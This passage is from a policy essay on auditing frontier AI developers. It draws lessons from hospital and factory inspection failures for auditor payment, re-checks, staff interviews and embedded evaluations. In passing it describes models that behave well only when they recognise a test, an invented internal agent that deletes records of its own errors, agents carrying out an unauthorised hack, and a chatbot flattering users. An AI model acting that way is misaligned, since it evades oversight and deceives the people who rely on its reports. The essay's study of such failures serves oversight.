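All the American schemes rely mainly on private auditors. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this and expects the federal bill to attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance experts and staff from government institutes, who would compete and build track records. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In that proposal, the government would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way to meet them.

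Private firms can probably hire specialists faster and pay them more than a government agency can. The argument about track records is less convincing. Suppose one company in 20 has a serious hidden failure in any given year, and a verifier has three clients for three years. Even if the verifier checks nothing, there is a 63% chance that none of its clients has such a failure, and its record will look perfect. Companies may also prefer a verifier known to be easy to satisfy. American hospital accreditors compete too, and they still missed many serious deficiencies.

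*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein and colleagues, 2024) compared auditing in nine other settings and recommended dividing the work between public bodies and private auditors. Stein and colleagues would have public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, because the risks are severe, the information is sensitive, and a company's claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors, under public supervision, could examine governance and security and test models from the outside. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public staff for this.

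This division seems sensible, because a government can protect state secrets and does not need a developer's repeat business. But public inspectors do not always inspect well. The inspectors who passed Stafford worked for a public body, and the CQC later lost much of its expertise when it reorganised itself. Governments that leave most of the work to private auditors will still need enough experts of their own to recognise a bad audit.

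### Whether audit rules protect the largest companies

Some critics suspect that large developers support regulation because it burdens their smaller rivals. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage.

The suspicion has some basis. An audit costs roughly the same however much the company earns, so a $2 million fee would be 20% of revenue for a company that earns $10 million a year and almost nothing for a very large one. Established companies can also influence the standards. California's working groups on auditing must include engineers from competing AI companies, who understand the technology but also know which requirements would suit their employers.

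The laws exempt small companies from compulsory audits. In Illinois, for example, a company with $10 million in revenue would not need an auditor. A company subject to the federal bill's yearly audit would have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so three audits at $2 million each would add at most 0.6% to that spending. The strictest federal duties would apply only to the largest developers. Not all of the industry supports these duties. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft.

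The federal bill would let the Under Secretary raise the exemption thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but lowering them would take a new law. If training becomes much cheaper, a small company could build a dangerous model without needing an auditor.

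## What the hospital cases imply for the design of AI audits

Under the American schemes for auditing AI developers, officials still have to write rules for auditors, and companies still have to negotiate contracts with them. The failures of hospital inspection, and the experiments on factories and clinics, can help guide those rules and contracts. But AI developers differ from hospitals in ways that weaken some of the lessons and strengthen a few.

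### Recurring causes of missed harm

Seven causes recur in the hospital and factory cases, and most of them have a counterpart at AI developers.

| Cause | Hospitals and factories | Closest counterpart at AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on self-declaration | Stafford; Morecambe Bay | Companies write the safety frameworks that auditors hold them to |
| Measures treated as goals | English star ratings; Stafford; Phoenix | The ChatGPT update of April 2025 |
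| Withheld facts | Stafford's surgical review; Morecambe Bay's Fielding review; the CQC's unpublished report on Whorlton Hall | Evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November study |
| Behaviour changed for the visitor | Whorlton Hall; American hospitals in survey weeks | Models that recognise a test |
| Payment by the inspected | American accreditors; Gujarat's auditors before the reform | Auditors under the Illinois law |
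| Regulators that did not share | Stafford; Morecambe Bay | No well-documented case yet |
| Findings not acted on | Phoenix; Stafford's review of children's care; Gujarat's audit reports | Many published warnings about models |

Stafford appears in most rows partly because a public inquiry examined it more closely than the other hospitals. The same faults may be common at hospitals that harmed nobody, so the table cannot show how much each fault matters. But changing who pays the inspector is not enough, since payment played no part in the failures at Stafford, Morecambe Bay or Phoenix. In several cases an official already had the critical document and did nothing with it.

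Serious findings about AI models may also be going unaddressed. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 outside evaluations of frontier models, published between March 2023 and August 2026. They contained 179 findings that met the paper's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no public record of the company making a specific, proportionate fix and linking it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of a wider set of 211 findings, and only one of those 40 cases involved binding action.

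The 86% probably overstates how often companies did nothing, because a company may fix a fault quietly or without crediting whoever found it. Outsiders cannot tell a quiet fix from no fix, but an auditor with inside access could find out by checking what the company did about each of last year's findings.

### Where AI developers differ from hospitals

England has well over a hundred hospital trusts, but only six companies signed the White House accord. Six companies are too few to fit a risk score to, or to run an experiment like the one in Gujarat, which involved 473 factories.

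Hospital deaths can be counted, and the count eventually led inspectors to Stafford. The gravest harms that AI developers try to prevent, such as a model helping someone start a pandemic, may have no precedent. A clean record is weak evidence of safety when the feared event is rare. If a catastrophe had a 2% chance of happening each year, there would be an 82% chance of ten years without one. Auditors therefore have to look for earlier signs, such as safeguards that failed without causing harm. Smaller harms are easier to count. OpenAI, for example, has estimated how many of its users show signs of psychosis or mania.

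Models also change much faster than hospitals. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so about three would come out between one yearly audit and the next. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

According to Gomez and colleagues, tests of a model cost the most and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Checks of controls such as access rules and monitoring stay valid longer. Reviews of governance, such as who can stop a launch, stay valid longest and cost the least. An auditor could reasonably review governance once a year and test models at every release. But governance reviews can be cheap because they consist of reading policies, and Stafford's policies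 were better than the care on its wards.

A surprise visit can catch hospital staff unprepared, but a model can still recognise a surprise test from the wording of the task. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model can come too late. Its example is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI carried out a hack too early in development for a final test to catch.

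AI auditors have some large advantages over hospital inspectors. A tester can run the same model a thousand times and change one detail each time, whereas no inspector could replay a night shift at Stafford. AI agents also leave logs of much of what they do. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), when METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, it had to read about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them extremely long, and 1.2 million file fragments that the agents had left on an unauthorised message board.

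Using AI to read this material cost roughly $400,000, and METR could not be sure that its AI readers were reliable. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an entire audit at their lowest level of assurance would cost between $300,000 and $600,000. Reading everything is expensive, unlike repeating a test, so auditors will usually need a tip about which logs matter.

### Eight design choices

The table grades the evidence for eight features of an audit system. "Experimental" means that researchers tested the feature in a randomised trial, and "observational" means that they compared cases without random assignment. "Inquiry finding" means that investigators traced a failure to the feature's absence. "Analogy" means only that other industries use the feature. The grades describe the evidence in its original setting, and applying any of it to AI requires the further assumption that it carries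 over.

| Design choice | Best evidence | Grade | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public body assigns the auditor and a common fund pays | Gujarat | Experimental, but only as part of a package | Officials must match scarce experts to companies |
| A second team re-checks a random sample | Gujarat; Medicare's validation surveys | Experimental as part of a package; observational | Takes up scarce experts' time twice |
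| Auditors interview staff in private | Stafford; Whorlton Hall | Inquiry finding | Secrets may leak |
| Staff and users have protected channels | A survey experiment in Bangladesh; Stafford | Experimental for reporting; inquiry finding for preventing harm | Many reports lead nowhere |
| The company discloses earlier critical reviews | Morecambe Bay | Inquiry finding | Companies may commission fewer candid reviews |
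| Regulators share concerns and evidence | Stafford; Morecambe Bay | Inquiry finding | More people hold sensitive information |
| Officials can act before a report is final | Stafford | Inquiry finding | False alarms delay safe products |
| Reports list what nobody examined | Financial auditing | Analogy | Readers may ignore the list |

### Assignment, pay and re-checks

Gujarat provides the best evidence for taking the choice of auditor away from the company, but other studies also offer some support. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that graded the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Stein and colleagues likewise expect auditors to be lenient when they hope the same company will choose them again, though their study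 of nine industries did not measure how well each system worked.

Paying auditors well probably has to be combined with re-checking their work. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

Money for audits could come from insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. They favour more research before anyone settles on a funding model. Insurers want accurate estimates of risk, but they lose no more than the policy limit, so they have less reason to care about the worst disasters. A levy would be small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second level costs $1 million or more, so auditing ten developers a year might cost a little over $10 million.

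Finding auditors to assign would be harder. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time at organisations that specialise in testing frontier AI for safety. Officials would have to exclude auditors without the right skills, but a lottery among two or three qualified ones is still better than letting the company choose.

Accreditation could help with that. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 AI assurance specialists. They mostly supported accrediting or certifying auditors but disagreed about who should do it, and some worried that it would not raise standards enough. Groves and colleagues also reserve the term "third-party" for reviewers who have no contract with the company. By that definition, an auditor hired under the Illinois law is a second party.

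Re-checks could work better for AI developers than for hospitals. Serious failure is so rare among hospitals that re-checking a few seldom exposes a careless inspector. But one developer makes many separate claims that a second team can check. Suppose an auditor confirms 200 claims and 10 of them are false. If a second team re-checks 40 at random, its sample has a 90% chance of including at least one false claim. The team should gather its own evidence instead of rereading the same records.

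It is less clear that re-checks have to be unannounced. A Danish trial, *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), randomly assigned hospitals to accreditation surveys with or without notice. The two groups did not differ in how well they met the performance indicators, according to PSNet's 2017 page of the same title. This result counts against concluding from Whorlton Hall that inspectors should always arrive unannounced.

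The likely explanation is that ordinary compliance changes little from day to day, whereas an abusive member of staff can behave well for an hour. Surprise inspections are therefore most useful for finding faults that people can hide quickly. An AI developer could not retrain a model overnight, but it could pause a risky internal project for a week. Auditors could announce most of their work and use short-notice checks only to see what the company is running that day.

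### Reaching the people who know

Staff at Stafford and Whorlton Hall knew the decisive facts, and staff at OpenAI knew of the unease about its April 2025 update. Auditors should choose whom to interview from a full staff list that includes people who have recently left. If they routinely interview many people, being interviewed will not mark anyone out as a complainer. Managers should not attend the interviews or learn who said what.

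Some people will stay silent even then. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested a way to encourage them to report, using telephone surveys of workers at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. The survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, whatever the workers had said, so anyone whose complaint became known could plausibly deny having made it.

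Compared with asking directly, this raised the reporting rate for physical harassment by 290%, from 1.5% to roughly 6%; for sexual harassment by 271%, from 1.8% to roughly 7%; and for threatening behaviour by 45%, from 9.9% to roughly 14%.

The analyst can still estimate the number of true complaints, because she knows how common the false ones are. Suppose 100 of a developer's 1,000 employees have felt pressure to skip a safety test, and all of them say so. The survey turns 20% of the other 900 answers into complaints, which adds about 180, for a total of 280. If the true number is *c*, the expected total is *c* + 0.2 × (1,000 − *c*), or 200 + 0.8*c*. Setting this equal to 280 gives *c* = 100.

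The method is less accurate in a small group. In a safety team of 30 with the same true rate of 10%, the estimate would typically be off by about nine percentage points. The method also measures only how common a problem is, so auditors would still need someone to explain what happened.

Users should also be able to report problems to the auditor as well as to the company. Relatives of patients helped to expose the harm at Stafford, and ChatGPT's users noticed its flattery at once. The volume of reports would be a difficulty, because if one user in a million reported a problem each week, a service with 800 million users would produce 800 reports a week. Most would lead to no finding, and some of the people at greatest risk would not complain, so families and doctors should be able to report as well.

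### Sharing documents and acting early

A developer should have to give its auditor a list of every critical review from recent years, including unfinished drafts, along with the instructions it gave each reviewer. The instructions matter because they can limit what a review covers. The Morecambe Bay trust, for example, told Dame Pauline Fielding not to reinvestigate the incidents that had prompted her review. This requirement may lead managers to commission fewer reviews or ask gentler questions. Letting the auditor read the reviews without publishing them would reduce that risk.

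Regulators should tell each other about a concern when they start to consider an investigation. A phone call at that stage would probably have stopped Stafford from gaining foundation status. But at Morecambe Bay, sharing information made things worse, because each body passed on reassurance it had received from another. So a regulator that passes on reassurance should also record who examined what.

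Officials also need to be able to act on a serious finding before the report is final. At Stafford, other regulators waited a year for the investigators' conclusions while patients remained at risk. The evidence required should depend on what the action would cost. A two-week launch delay that costs $20 million is worthwhile if it has more than a 2% chance of preventing a failure that would do $1 billion of harm. Many such delays will turn out to be unnecessary, so orders to delay a launch should lapse unless officials renew them.

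Without such powers, even very good access may achieve little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes this point about evaluators who work inside a developer but whose findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

### Reports that list what nobody examined

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to list the risks and information the auditor did not cover, and explain why. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against the company, as financial auditors do.

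In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let several outside groups work on its premises. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who would spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

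Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. Outsiders cannot yet judge who is right, but they know months before any result is due that a clean result might cover very little.

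### An audit year at an invented developer

Suppose Larkfield, an invented developer with 900 staff, releases three models in a year. All eight design choices are in force, and nine things go wrong.

| Failure at Larkfield | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Managers report 10 of 200 safety checks as done when they were not | Probably found | The second team re-checks 40 of them |
| A security consultant was told to ignore the research computers | Found | Larkfield must disclose the review and its instructions |
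| Testers feel that a new model flatters users | Probably found | The auditor interviews staff in private |
| A chatbot reinforces some users' delusions | Found late | Families report it after several months |
| An AI agent used internally deletes records of its own errors | Found and stopped | An engineer's tip leads the auditor to the right logs |
| Two executives hide a training run on rented computers | Missed | No record or interview reveals it |
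| A model behaves well whenever it recognises a test | Missed | The second team's tests are recognisable too |
| Experts all trust a test that does not measure the danger | Missed | The second team trusts it too |
| A small update in November weakens a safeguard | Missed until the next audit | The auditor tested that safeguard in September |

Whether the auditor hears about the testers' unease depends on who is interviewed. Twelve of the 150 people who worked on the launch tested the model. Suppose each tester has a one in four chance of mentioning the flattery if interviewed. If the auditor interviews 60 of the 150 at random, the chance of hearing about it is about 72%. If the auditor instead picks 60 at random from all 900 staff, the chance falls to about 18%. The auditor should therefore draw a random sample from people close to the decision.

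The case of the agent that deletes records is the clearest success. The engineer uses the protected channel in July, the auditor confirms the problem from the logs, and officials suspend the agent within days. Without the power to act early, officials would have to wait for the annual report.

This audit misses the hidden training run because it is roughly at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four levels, where they say audits cannot detect undisclosed training runs or long-running concealment. At the third level, auditors would track the company's use of computing power closely enough to reveal a large secret run, but nobody can yet do that reliably. Until someone can, exposing the run would depend on one of the few people who knew about it coming forward.

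Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions should lapse when the conditions behind them change. That works only if somebody recognises the change as important, and Larkfield's engineers thought the November update was too minor to report. Automatic daily tests of the safeguard might have caught the change.

The model that recognises tests is the most worrying of the nine, because none of the eight design choices is aimed at it. Logs of real use could show that it behaves differently outside tests, but only if the misbehaviour is visible in them and somebody thinks to look.

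By the estimates above, the audit might cost $1 million, re-checking a fifth of it another $200,000, and the log investigation up to $400,000. For about $1.6 million, Larkfield's overseers learn of five of the nine failures. An honest auditor would report that it had not tried to verify all of Larkfield's computing, and that good test results might not carry over to real use.

### Whether a flawed audit is worse than none

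Critics object that an audit that misses four of nine failures could do more harm than good, because people will trust the company too much. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that analyses DNA evidence, uses the term "audit washing" for an audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system. It cites research on New York City's rules for hiring software, under which an audit can comply with the law without fully checking for bias.

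Financial auditing has a similar problem, which Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap". The public believes an audit guarantees there is no fraud, but auditors promise much less. The hospital cases also support the objection. Monitor approved the Morecambe Bay trust partly because the CQC seemed satisfied, so the CQC's weak check did harm beyond missing the danger.

The usual defense of imperfect audits, that without them people would have only the company's word, is partly persuasive. The inspectorate that passed Stafford Hospital later exposed the harm there, and Gujarat's factories polluted less under the new auditing rules even though the auditors' reports were still imperfect.

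Whether a flawed audit helps depends on how many failures it catches and how much less cautious people become when a model passes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI models are dangerous and harm rises in proportion to use. If an audit catches 60% of the dangerous models and developers fix them, 20 remain. Customers could then use the models that passed up to 2.5 times as much before total harm exceeded the level with no audit. If most dangerous models can detect the tests and the audit catches only 12%, 44 remain, and a 14% increase in use would cancel the benefit.

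The objection is right about weak audits that people trust, but it is a poor argument for having no audits. Mowshowitz (2026) is sensible about the OpenAI pilots in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes them because nobody forced the company to accept outside assessors, but points out that they fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

A passing result is most dangerous when it leads regulators to reduce or drop other checks. England gave its three-star hospitals less supervision, and American state inspectors stop routine visits to accredited hospitals. California will let courts consider an audit when someone sues a developer, which is reasonable if they also consider what the auditor could not see. Until auditors can show that they catch most serious failures, a clean report should not exempt a developer from any other scrutiny.
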